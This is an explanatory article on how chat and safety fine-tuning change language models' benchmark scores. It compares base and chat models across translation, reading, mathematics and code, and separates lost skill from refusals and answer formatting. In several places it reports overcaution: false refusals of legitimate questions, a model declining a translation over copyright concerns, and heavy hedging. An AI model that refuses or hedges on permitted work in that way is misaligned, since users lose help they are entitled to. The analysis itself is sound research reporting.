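# Side Effects of Chat and Safety Fine-Tuning on Language Model Capabilities

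## Base models, chat models and the scores that compare them

A large language model begins as a base model, a neural network trained only to predict the next piece of text. Companies turn it into a chat model by training it further to answer users' requests, write answers that people like and refuse requests that could cause harm. This further training, called fine-tuning or post-training, also affects tasks it was not aimed at, such as translation, reading comprehension and mathematics. Researchers call a resulting drop in performance an alignment tax. A drop can mean that the model has lost a skill, or only that it has begun to refuse questions or to add greetings and notes that an automatic scorer counts as mistakes. A benchmark score alone is not enough to tell these cases apart.

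Bawden and Yvon (2023), in *Investigating the Translation Performance of a Large Multilingual Language Model*, prompted BLOOM, a base model that the BigScience research project trained on 46 languages, to translate the French sentence "Il dit avoir conçu une sonnette de porte Wi-Fi" into English. BLOOM wrote "He says he conceived a Wi-Fi doorbell", a fair translation, and then added Spanish, German and Italian versions. The prompt had the form "French: … = English:", and a text that starts like that could well be a multilingual phrase list, so more languages are a plausible continuation.

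A chat model might open with "Of course! Here is your translation", give the English sentence, and add a note that the French verb can also mean "designed". Another might refuse because the line could come from a copyrighted article. These examples are invented, but *On the Implications of Verbose LLM Outputs* (Briakou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) examines real outputs much like them. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro offered more than one German version of the fragment "more miniature stuff", depending on the level of formality. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused to translate a line of dialogue about alarms into German, because quotations might be under copyright, and offered a summary instead.

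### What each stage of training adds

Developers first pretrain a language model on a large body of text. BLOOM's developers used 1.6 terabytes, 30% of it English. At each point in a text, the model gives a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that did come next. The model gains knowledge of French or arithmetic because it helps with prediction. It treats instructions as more text to continue. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta. After the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it wrote "George W. Bush" and continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, a gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B,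 a chat model, gave Bush's name and dates in office and stopped.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the pretraining objective but changes the training text. The model trains on example requests paired with good answers, and only the answers count towards the training loss, so it learns to write answers rather than imitate users. SFT uses much less data than pretraining. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used about 13,000 prompts for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the pattern for later assistants. *Instella* (2025), an open recipe, uses 2.3 million pairs. The form of the output changes quickly. Lambert describes an exercise in which a one-billion-parameter base model at first rambles and repeats the prompt, but after a few hundred training steps gives concise answers and then stops. BLOOM failed to do this in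 the doorbell example.

SFT does not teach the model which of two acceptable answers people would rather have. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) supplies that. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine outputs for the same prompt. On these rankings they trained a reward model, a second network that gives any answer a single number. Training fits the numbers so that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

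$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two rewards. Equal rewards mean even odds, a lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of two means 88%. The language model then writes answers to a fresh set of prompts, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring answers more likely. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ it maximises, on average,

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^{\text{RL}}(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

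Here $\pi^{\text{RL}}$ is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, and $\pi^{\text{SFT}}$ is the probability that the model gave to it after SFT. The second term penalizes the model for drifting from its SFT version. Averaged over the model's own answers, this penalty is proportional to the KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and $\beta$ sets its strength.

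That formula doesn't include benchmark scores. If the contractors liked a friendly opening sentence, the model earns reward for writing one, regardless of how it affects a comparison with a reference translation. The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, its base model, 85% of the time, but it scored lower than GPT-3 on some reading and translation benchmarks.

Later recipes vary. *Instella* trains the model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model. *Rufus-Air* (2026) uses an existing reward model and collects no new human labels. Many developers also add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers, for example to mathematics problems. Post-training can therefore improve skills as well as damage them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), capability gains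 since early 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used, and less from larger models alone.

Researchers disagree about how deeply fine-tuning changes a model. According to the "superficial alignment hypothesis", a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and later training only selects a format for talking to users. If so, most drops in scores after fine-tuning should also be due to format. Lambert rejects the hypothesis, pointing out that reinforcement learning on some mathematics problems can raise a base model's scores across many reasoning tests. If later training can improve a model that much, there is little reason to assume that it cannot also weaken some capabilities.

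Safety training is the part of fine-tuning that teaches a model to refuse or handle harmful requests. It mostly takes place within SFT and RLHF. Developers include harmful requests in the data, paired with refusals or careful answers, and reward the safer of two outputs. The priority they give to safety differs between models. The contractors who produced training data for InstructGPT put helpfulness first, even when a request might be harmful, and put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation. *Instella* lists safety among the aims of its preference training. Safety training mainly changes what the model will refuse, and the model can learn the wrong boundary. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, warns that a model may turn down a legitimate question about a sensitive topic because it resembles the harmful requests from training. Refusing a harmless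 or legitimate request is called a false refusal.

### How a question reaches the model

Before a chat model receives a question, software normally wraps it in a chat template, a set of fixed markers that separate user and assistant turns. In the widely used ChatML format, each turn consists of an opening marker, the name of the role, the message and a closing marker. A third role, system, holds standing instructions from the developer. The wrapped text ends with an assistant turn that is open but empty. The model writes its answer there and then produces the closing marker.

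Base models and chat models therefore usually receive the same question as different text. Base models are designed for plain text, while fine-tuned models work better with structured turns, according to the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of multilingual models. Omitting the chat template puts the chat model at a disadvantage, but including it may give the base model markers that were not in its training data. The distinction between base and chat models is not always clear, however. The developers of PLaMo 2 had already used their turn separator and question-and-answer data in pretraining, according to the *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025). The small Qwen3 base models in *DUET* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning, come with their own chat template. Using a model like PLaMo 2 as the baseline may miss some of the effect of chat training, because the baseline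 already includes part of it.

A base model needs some other cue about what kind of answer should follow, and a few-shot prompt provides one by showing solved examples before the question. Bawden and Yvon gave BLOOM a single translation pair, "je m'ennuie" and "I'm bored", followed by a separator and the new sentence to translate. When BLOOM translated from English into Hindi, an automatic language detector classed 509 of 2,507 outputs as something other than Hindi when the prompt had no example, and 76 when it had one.

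Ouyang and colleagues tried the same thing with GPT-3. They put a prefix before each request to get the model to follow instructions, and contractors then preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time, down from 85%. A better prompt alone had produced some of the improvement that came from fine-tuning. Researchers who compare a chat model with a base model have to decide whether to give the base model such a prefix, and the size of any gain or loss they measure depends on that choice.

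### What the scores measure

Accuracy is the share of questions a model gets right. Exact match is the share of outputs that are identical to the expected answer. F1 measures how closely the words in the output match those in the expected answer, and both missing and surplus words lower it. BLEU scores translations from 0 to 100 by the word sequences they share with a human reference translation. COMET is a family of neural networks that predict how human judges would rate a translation.

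*M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, sorts translation metrics into the same two families, those that count overlap with a reference and those learned by a neural network. The learned metrics track meaning more closely. But developers built both kinds to rate translations, and a translation with a greeting in front of it is not purely a translation.

Evaluators can determine which option a model picked on a multiple-choice question in two ways. One is to compare the probabilities the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D as the next token. The other is to let the model write an answer and search the text for a letter. Lambert reports that comparing probabilities is more common for models fresh from pretraining, while exact match on written answers is standard after post-training. The probability method scores only the options, so the model has no opportunity to refuse or add a note.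 Accuracy on written answers can therefore reflect behavior that the probability method misses on the same questions.

Scorers of written answers also differ in strictness. Strict scoring compares the whole raw output with the expected answer, while tolerant scoring first extracts the answer from the output. Tolerant scoring can still miss a correct answer. The mathematics scorer in *DUET*, for example, reads only the last expression in a LaTeX box, so a correct number in an ordinary sentence gets no credit. Models learn such answer formats from their training data, and the formats can conflict. Lambert mentions two popular mathematics datasets, one with boxed answers and one with answers after the words "The answer is", and notes that training on both can work worse than training on one. Lambert adds that some changes of prompt format reduce a score from 60% to nearly zero.

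### Three reasons for a lower score

Suppose the expected answer to the doorbell request is "He says he conceived a Wi-Fi doorbell". Exact match gives zero to BLOOM's output, the chatty answer and the refusal, although two of the three contain a usable translation. It would also give zero to a model that could no longer translate French. A score can fall because the model can no longer do the task, because it refuses to, or because it does the task in a form that the scoring method does not accept.

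A lower score after fine-tuning does not by itself show that a model has lost an ability. Lambert recounts an experiment by Chu and colleagues in which a model learned to follow written route instructions through city streets. The model trained on compass directions but was tested on left and right. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) lowered its accuracy per step on the changed task from 80.8% to 1.3%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 91.8%. Lambert concludes that SFT destroyed the model's earlier spatial reasoning. That may be right, but a model that could still follow the route would also score near zero if it kept answering "north" where the scorer expected "left".

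Refusals are easier to spot, because the output contains no attempt at the task. In *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard*, Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B, a chat model from Meta, translate social media posts. The model refused about 3% of one French collection when the prompt had no style instructions, and up to 8% when the instructions included keeping the profanity. Each refusal lowers the average COMET score, but doesn't reflect how well the model translates the posts it accepts.

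Bawden and Yvon measured the effect of form directly by cutting each output off after the first translation and scoring it again. The table gives BLEU scores for BLOOM and mT0-XXL on English news translated into French. mT0-XXL is a different model, fine-tuned on many tasks written as instructions.

| Model | What the scorer received | No example in the prompt | One example |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | Raw output | 14.9 | 27.8 |
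| BLOOM | First translation only | 32.2 | 36.3 |
| mT0-XXL | Raw output | 29.3 | 25.2 |
| mT0-XXL | First translation only | 29.2 | 25.2 |

On raw outputs without an example in the prompt, the fine-tuned model, mT0-XXL, scores about twice as high as BLOOM. When the extra text after the translation is cut, BLOOM scores higher, though the translations themselves have not changed. mT0-XXL had led only because it stopped in time. On Flores-101, another translation benchmark, mT0-XXL still led 55.3 to 26.9 after the cut, in the same translation direction and again without examples. The two models also differ in more than fine-tuning, so the gap between them does not measure the effect of fine-tuning. But the comparison does show that a base model can lose points for errors of form. A chat model's score may therefore rise without any gain in skill, and it may also fall without any loss of skill.

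Some failures are hard to classify as either lost ability or wrong form. Adding a single example to the prompt removes most of BLOOM's wrong-language outputs, which otherwise look like inability. Whether BLOOM "can" translate into Hindi therefore depends on the prompt, and a user who types a plain request gets little from an ability that appears only with a well-chosen example. The cause still affects the fix, because a skill that no prompt recovers requires different training, whereas surplus text may need only one more line in the prompt. In *Prompting LLMs* (2025), a study of translation length, an instruction to output only the translation worked so well that the researchers needed no filter to clean up the outputs.

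## What chat training did to benchmark scores

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, used the term "alignment tax" for a general concern that aligned models may be weaker than raw ones. Their work at Anthropic was an early attempt to measure the tax, but it did not yet involve RLHF. They put a 4,600-word prompt in front of each task, made up of 14 invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. They also trained copies of their models to behave as though the prompt were always there, a method they called context distillation. The training minimizes

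$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big)$$

where $C$ is the prompt, $X$ is ordinary text, $p_0$ is the original model and $p_\theta$ is the copy in training. The divergence reaches zero when the copy gives the same probabilities without the prompt as the original gives with it.

The models ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. On two tests of writing Python functions, the prompt made the smaller models much worse and the 13-billion and 52-billion models better. On Lambada, which asks for the last word of a passage, the prompt and the distillation both lowered scores slightly, in both small and large models. Changing the layout of the Lambada questions affected scores far more than either did. Askell and colleagues warned that stronger methods than a prompt might reduce performance more.

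### InstructGPT's gains and losses

The best-known figures for the tax come from Ouyang and colleagues, who measured it on InstructGPT. They worried that if aligned models do worse on tasks people care about, people have a reason to use unaligned ones. They compared GPT-3 with a version after SFT and a version after reinforcement learning with the PPO algorithm. The table gives results for the largest size, 175 billion parameters, with solved examples in the prompt.

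| Task | Measure | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French to English translation | BLEU | 39.93 | 35.07 | 26.58 |
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | F1 | 69.75 | 65.90 | 51.95 |
| DROP (questions that need counting or comparing) | F1 | 35.27 | 35.85 | 27.78 |
| QuAC (a conversation about a passage) | F1 | 45.38 | 48.77 | 36.00 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | Accuracy, % | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 |
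| WSC (what a pronoun refers to) | Accuracy, % | 79.8 | 77.9 | 65.4 |
| RTE (whether a passage supports a conclusion) | Accuracy, % | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 |
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite misconceptions) | True and informative, % | 25.1 | 27.1 | 75.2 |

Most of the losses appear in the PPO column. SFT lowered the BLEU score by almost five points and the F1 score on SQuADv2 by four, but it left DROP unchanged and improved QuAC. The difference between the SFT and PPO columns doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the PPO model started from a different SFT model. The model in the SFT column went through the example answers 16 times, while the one used to start PPO went through them twice, with some pretraining text mixed in. Ouyang and colleagues later recovered most of the losses by adding pretraining text to the reinforcement learning as well, and they called that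 version InstructGPT.

The largest gain was on TruthfulQA, which has questions such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. The share of answers that were both true and informative tripled. Part of this gain came from caution. When the prompt told the PPO model to reply "I have no comment" unless it was certain, 94% of its answers were true but only 59% were both true and informative. Summaries also improved. Their ROUGE-L score, which measures overlap with a reference summary, rose from 19.6 to 22.7. But the paper prints identical figures for summaries of news articles and of Reddit posts, so one row is probably a copying error.

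### Longer answers or lost skill

The biggest losses are on BLEU and F1, which penalize surplus words. One DROP question asks which age group in a city had the second most people, and the expected answer is "25 to 44". If a model writes "It was people aged 25 to 44", its answer contains all three expected words, but F1 drops from 100 to 60 because the other four words are surplus. BLEU also falls, because surplus words add word sequences that aren't in the reference translation.

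Ouyang and colleagues cut each output at the first line break. That removes a note on a new line, but not extra words in the first line. If a model opened with "Here is the translation:" and a line break, the scorer would receive no translation. They did not report how long the answers on these tasks were, or rescore them after removing surplus text. They noticed that InstructGPT hedges, and suspected that the contractors had rewarded humility, as their instructions told them to. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there is no way to predict this accurately. A reply like that would score close to zero on a reading test even if the model had understood the passage.

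Long answers cannot explain two of the other drops they measured. On HellaSwag, the evaluators compared the probabilities of four ready-made endings, so verbosity could not affect the score, but accuracy still fell by three points over about 10,000 questions. On WSC, the scorer only checks whether the output contains the expected name or the expected name contains the output, so a full sentence is not penalized. The PPO model got 68 of 104 questions right, against 83 for GPT-3. Hedging could explain some of the losses on WSC.

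On DROP, by contrast, SFT lowered the score from 27.53 to 15.79 when the prompt contained no solved examples. With four example passages the loss disappeared, so the SFT model could still do the task and had mainly needed to see what an answer should look like. Examples helped much less with translation, where the PPO model lost 14.8 BLEU points without them and 13.4 with 15. The model's French may have become weaker, or it may have had a habit of rewording or explaining that persisted despite the 15 examples, and the published scores are not enough to tell which.

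### Do larger models pay less?

A month after InstructGPT, Anthropic published results that looked much better. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) gave "an almost-categorical no" to the question of whether alignment training compromises the capabilities of large models. They trained models of many sizes on human preferences for helpful and harmless answers, then averaged accuracy over seven benchmarks. Small models showed "severe" alignment taxes, meaning that their accuracy fell after the training. The 13-billion and 52-billion-parameter models scored higher than their base versions when the prompt contained no examples, and about the same when it did. Bai and colleagues called the improvement an alignment bonus and warned that work on small models alone could mislead people about large ones.

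Python coding followed the same pattern, although the human feedback contained hardly any code. RLHF made small code models worse and large ones modestly better. Putting a few examples of good code in the base model's prompt worked slightly better than RLHF.

Size may not fully explain why the large models did well. The human feedback came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so the training data suited models of that size, as Bai and colleagues noted. They also listed the answer options in the multiple-choice questions. This raised the scores of large models and lowered those of small ones, which accounts for part of the sudden improvement with size.

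InstructGPT doesn't fit the rule that larger models pay less. These are the points lost between GPT-3 and the PPO model, again with examples in the prompt:

| Task | 1.3 billion parameters | 6 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| French to English translation (BLEU) | 9.7 | 5.5 | 13.4 |
| SQuADv2 (F1) | 10.8 | 10.0 | 17.8 |
| DROP (F1) | 3.8 | 3.0 | 7.5 |

The largest model's scores fell the most on all three benchmarks. The choice of benchmarks probably explains some of the disagreement. Five of the seven that Bai and colleagues used are multiple-choice tests, where a chatty style does little harm. Their large models improved on every benchmark except TriviaQA, which calls for a short written answer. But both groups also tested HellaSwag, where the large Anthropic models improved and the 175-billion-parameter PPO model got worse. The training also differed. Ouyang and colleagues used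 a 6-billion-parameter reward model for every model size, including 175 billion, while Bai and colleagues trained larger reward models and skipped SFT on written demonstrations. Nobody has tested one group's training method on the other's benchmarks, so the cause is still uncertain.

### Translating computer code

Code translation avoids some of these scoring problems because a program's output can be checked as right or wrong. In *Unraveling the Potential of Large Language Models in Code Translation*, Tao, Yu and colleagues (2024) wrote solutions to 164 programming problems in 14 languages and had models translate them between Python and each of the other 13. They ran every translation against test cases, so comments and unusual variable names didn't affect the score. They compared 13 tuned models with their base versions, using two solved examples in the prompt, and concluded that instruction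 tuning (SFT on written instructions) harms code translation.

The results support a weaker claim. Only four of the 13 models had instruction tuning and no other extra training. Three were sizes of CodeLlama, a family of code models from Meta. Their accuracy rose 1.67 points at 7 billion parameters but fell 0.21 points at 13 billion and 2.84 at 34 billion. The fourth, StarChat-α, which is built on a code model called StarCoderBase, lost 1.10 points. Each accuracy score is an average over about 4,300 translations, so the drop at 13 billion amounts to nine translations.

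Three more models combine instruction tuning with further training on Python or on ordinary text. Two of them, StarChat-β and CodeGen2.5-7B-Instruct, fall much further below their base models, by 8.87 and 12.76 points. But Tao and colleagues also tested versions with the extra training and no instruction tuning, and StarChat-β scored 2.1 points higher than its version and CodeGen2.5-7B-Instruct 6.9 points higher. The extra pretraining caused the drops, and instruction tuning seems to have reversed part of them. Of all seven instruction-tuned models, four were less accurate than the closest version without instruction tuning, and three were more accurate.

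Tao and colleagues suggest that instruction data teaches a model to turn plain-language requests into code, which is a different task from translating code into other code. That is plausible for CodeLlama-34B, which lost 4.6 points when translating out of Python but only 1.1 when translating into it. The prompt mattered far more than the tuning. The untuned 34B model correctly translated 51% of programs out of Python without solved examples and 73% with two. The smallest CodeLlama model gained from tuning and the largest lost, the reverse of what Bai and colleagues found.

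### Recent open models

Developers now publish many models in both base and chat versions, which makes direct comparison easier. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports accuracy for four model families, with each model tested in its own format. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, the chat versions of Qwen2.5 and Mistral matched their base models at 71% and 58%. OLMo 2 rose from 56% to 57% and Llama 3.1 from 64% to 67%. With 1,140 questions, sampling error is around 1.5 points per score, so these results are close to no change. TruthfulQA scores rose in every family, by between 6 and 17 points, so neither benchmark shows any sign of a general loss of capability.

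*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on a family of open Swiss models, covers a wider set of tests. It reports scores for those models and several competitors before and after post-training, with the chat models' optional reasoning mode switched off. Each cell below shows the base score, then the chat score, in percent.

| Benchmark | Apertus 1.5 8B | OLMo 3 7B | Qwen3.5 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
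|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 62.9 → 70.5 | 59.4 → 67.1 | 76.7 → 83.7 | 60.7 → 72.4 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 38.5 → 48.8 | 33.0 → 52.7 | 58.4 → 76.0 | 36.1 → 48.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 66.2 → 78.5 | 67.6 → 83.5 | 87.0 → 94.8 | 50.5 → 84.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 49.0 → 56.2 | 46.9 → 57.5 | 51.8 → 59.1 | 44.2 → 55.0 |
| BBH (mixed reasoning) | 60.2 → 68.5 | 63.9 → 58.9 | 84.4 → 84.1 | 65.2 → 72.0 |
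| AGIEval (exams written for people) | 37.2 → 45.4 | 35.0 → 37.1 | 58.0 → 39.0 | 35.5 → 38.0 |
| HumanEval (writing Python functions) | 81.8 → 68.8 | 81.4 → 81.6 | 93.5 → 88.3 | 75.7 → 65.1 |

Scores for knowledge, mathematics and truthfulness rise in all four models, sometimes by a lot. The losses are scattered, and several look more like effects of the test settings than of the training. Qwen3.5 9B drops 19 points on AGIEval while gaining almost 18 on MMLU-Pro, and it seems unlikely that a model would forget that much exam material while improving that much on other exams. On HumanEval, where the base score is 81.8, Xu and colleagues give two different scores for the finished Apertus 8B model. The score is 68.8 in their comparison with competitors, a loss of 13 points, and 85.5 in a table that follows the model through its training, a gain of nearly four.

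Xu and colleagues warn that the standard evaluation software can make chat models look worse than they are, because its default settings, including few-shot prompts and tight limits on answer length, are suited to base models. The base and chat runs in the table may also have used different prompts, so small differences between paired scores mean little.

The scores after each stage are easier to compare, because every version is already a chat model. Between SFT and the final release, the average over 37 benchmarks rose from 47.3 to 55.0 for the 8B model and from 52.2 to 61.2 for the 70B model, but some scores fell at individual stages. Training on pairs of better and worse answers cut the 70B model's BBH score from 75.2 to 66.7. The last stage for the 8B model used about 8,000 safety prompts to bring its answers closer to a published charter of values. This improved agreement with the charter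 by 10 points but lowered the model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 44.6 to 41.4. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on another open model, shows no such drops on the three benchmarks it tracks. That model's MMLU-Pro score rose from 50.4 before SFT to 50.7 after it and 57.3 after preference training, and its score on the AIME mathematics competition rose from 47 to 53 to 70.

Training for one skill can also hurt another without erasing it. In a separate experiment, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of the 8B base model, one on answers preceded by written reasoning and one on answers alone. When allowed to reason, the first model scored 7 to 18 points higher in mathematics than the second did without reasoning, but 12 to 14 points lower on two tests of following instructions. It scored lower on those tests mainly because about a quarter of its reasoning texts fell into repetition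 and never reached an answer.

The three tasks on which InstructGPT lost the most are missing from these comparisons. The main tables in *Apertus 1.5* report SQuADv2 scores only for base models, DROP scores only for chat models, and no translation scores for base models. Recent comparisons show that chat models usually do better than their base models on exams and mathematics, but there is very little recent evidence on whether newer recipes still weaken translation or reading with short written answers.

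### Losses that an average hides

An unchanged average score can also hide gains and losses that cancel out. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) argues that averages are a poor measure of knowledge, because learning the name of one US president does not make up for forgetting another. The paper compares models before and after training, question by question. It defines forgetting as the share of questions a model got right before training and wrong after, and backward transfer as the share it got wrong before and right after.

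Some of these changes are only luck, because a model that guesses may guess right the first time and wrong the second. For questions with $k$ options, Harmon and colleagues subtract an estimate of how often this happens:

$$F_{\text{true}} = \max\left(F - \frac{1-a_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{post}}),\ 0\right)$$

Here $a_{\text{pre}}$ and $a_{\text{post}}$ are the accuracies before and after training. Suppose a model's accuracy stays at 60% on a test with four options, but 10% of the questions go from right to wrong and another 10% from wrong to right. The formula estimates that 5.3% of the questions were lucky guesses, which leaves 4.7% as forgotten.

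The study covers almost 30 combinations of model and training, on 12 benchmarks. Base models got a few examples to teach them the answer format, which removes one source of unfairness. Instruction tuning of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 caused low to moderate forgetting, with the highest rates on questions about culture and general knowledge, but it clearly improved mathematics. This suggests that a model can lose some facts without a change in its MMLU score, because it improves elsewhere. Larger models forgot less, which agrees with Bai and colleagues. The losses were much smaller than in most earlier experiments in which researchers trained a model on one task after another.

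Harmon and colleagues also read individual outputs and found that some of the worst apparent forgetting came from the format of the answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct seemed to get worse in almost every category, mainly because it did not follow the prompt and sometimes wrote stray text in several languages. Models trained heavily on code answered with a number from the options when the scorer required a letter, or put the answer inside a Python program. Even the corrected measure therefore counts a question as forgotten when a model stops answering it in the required format, and the model may still be able to answer some of these questions correctly.

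## What safety training does to reasoning accuracy

The comparisons so far measure chat training as a whole, including its safety data. Researchers isolate the effect of the safety data in two ways. Some train a finished model further on harmful requests paired with refusals. Others train two models on the same data, but leave the safety examples out for one of them. The large losses in reasoning accuracy come from the first method, and most of those experiments use reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer.

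### Refusals added to a finished model

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, fine-tuned all the weights of s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. They tried two kinds of refusal. Those in DirectRefusal, their own dataset, all follow the same short piece of reasoning, while those in SafeChain, an existing dataset, follow long reasoning about the request. Training ran for five passes through the data.

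They then tested the models on AIME24 (30 math contest problems), GPQA (very hard multiple-choice science questions) and MATH500 (500 competition problems). They also counted how many of 1,000 harmful prompts got a harmful answer. All figures are percentages.

| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model before reasoning training | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.70 |
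| s1.1-32B | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.40 |
| s1.1-32B with short refusals | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.80 |
| s1.1-32B with reasoned refusals | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.80 |

Training s1.1-32B on short refusals almost eliminated harmful answers, but it lowered average accuracy by 31 points, to below that of the chat model it was built from. Training on refusals that included reasoning halved the harmful answers and lowered accuracy by seven points. Huang and colleagues called this loss of accuracy a "safety tax" and concluded that it seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training.

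The 31-point loss is far too large to be chance. The seven-point loss is less certain, because almost half of that drop in the average comes from just three problems on AIME24, where the model went from solving 12 to solving nine.

Huang and colleagues also tested two other reasoning models built on the same chat model, using only GPQA. Training on short refusals lowered each model's accuracy by about 15 points. Training on reasoned refusals lowered LIMO32B's accuracy by eight points and did not make it safer, since its rate of harmful answers went from 29.5% to 30.5%. The other model, which DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its large reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, lost only 1.01 points with reasoned refusals (from 55.56% to 54.55%, or two of 198 questions). Its rate of harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. Another DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain answers, and Huang and colleagues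 conjectured that safety data lowers accuracy less when it resembles what the model would write itself.

### Three studies with little measured loss

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) concluded in *SafeChain* that fine-tuning on their safety data preserved performance on all six of their mathematics and coding benchmarks. To build the data, they had a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model answer each of 50,000 requests five times, and kept a request only if a safety classifier passed all five answers. This left 40,000 examples, and 55% of the requests were harmless. They then fine-tuned two smaller DeepSeek models on the data for two epochs.

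Jiang and colleagues' scores are more mixed than that. On MATH-500, the 7-billion-parameter model went from 83.4% to 83.6% and the 8-billion-parameter model from 86.6% to 83.2%. On AIME 2024, the first went from 12 solved problems to 10 and the second from five to 13, but such swings are mostly noise on a test with 30 problems. The 7-billion model's largest gain, from 39.0% to 63.4% on the Python test HumanEval, is doubtful because Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, got 89.6% from the same model before any safety training. Jiang and colleagues' settings for generating code probably held the starting score down. Their results rule out a collapse like the one after short refusals, but they don't show that safety training improved coding. The safety gain was also modest, with safe answers to one set of harmful requests rising from 36.4% to 53.4%.

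Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, turned the base model LLaMA 7B, an early open model from Meta, into a chat model by fine-tuning it on 20,000 general instructions plus between 100 and 2,000 safety examples. A few hundred safety examples, about 3% of the data, made the model substantially safer. Even with 2,000, accuracy fell only slightly, from 77.16% to 77.09% on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), from 34.8% to 34.6% on OpenBookQA (school science) and from 79.65% to 79.33% on PIQA (everyday physical tasks).

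These benchmarks give the model answers to choose from and don't require written reasoning, so a model could stop writing out its reasoning without lowering its score. LLaMA 7B also had no reasoning training for safety tuning to undo. Bianchi and colleagues tried no more than 2,000 safety examples and wrote that they were certain a larger number would eventually do damage. Up to that limit, false refusals increased as they added examples.

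*Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of open chat models, includes tests that require working through a problem. Its developers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 939,000 prompts, 12% of them about safety or other requests the model should refuse. They then repeated the training without the safety datasets.

| Benchmark | With safety data | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Safety (average of several tests) | 93.1 | 74.7 |
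| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 76.2 | 76.9 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 31.5 | 32.6 |
| BBH (mixed reasoning) | 67.9 | 68.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 62.1 | 62.0 |
| HumanEval (Python functions) | 86.2 | 84.5 |
| DROP (reading with counting) | 61.3 | 59.4 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 72.8 | 71.0 |

The developers called safety data "orthogonal" to the rest, meaning that it changes safety and leaves other skills roughly as they were. The benchmark results are consistent with this. With the safety data, the model scored about one point lower in mathematics and almost two points higher in coding, reading and instruction following. Its average across the 11 benchmarks other than safety was 57.1 with the safety data and 56.5 without. Some of that difference may come from the amount of data, because the run without safety examples had 12% fewer prompts and scores generally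 improved as the developers added data.

### Later tests on reasoning models

*How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Loye and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of safe answers for training four reasoning models. Each training set had 1,000 safe answers to disguised harmful questions and 100 ordinary answers to harmless ones. When the safe answers included some reasoning, average accuracy on mathematics and coding changed by between −5.3 and +2.1 points. In the best case, a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model trained on short reasoning, average accuracy rose from 73.5% to 75.3% while the success rate of attacks fell from 52.0% to 1.3%. Safety can therefore improve greatly without a loss of accuracy, even when safety training comes last.

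A year later, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeated the original experiment in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. After training on DirectRefusal, s1.1-32B's average over four benchmarks fell from 68.4% to 47.0%, and s1.1-7B's fell from 57.8% to 18.5%. These results confirm that training on short refusals lowers accuracy, but the size of the drop is still uncertain. After the same training on the same data, s1.1-32B scored 48.8% on MATH500 in the first study and 74.4% in the second.

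Differences in scoring may explain part of that gap. Xie and colleagues allowed 5,000 tokens for the reasoning and the answer together, which is a low limit for a model that generates long reasoning. Before any safety training, s1.1-7B scored 28.7% on MMLU-Pro, while an ordinary chat model of the same size scored 57.4%. The reasoning model probably reached the token limit before answering many of the questions.

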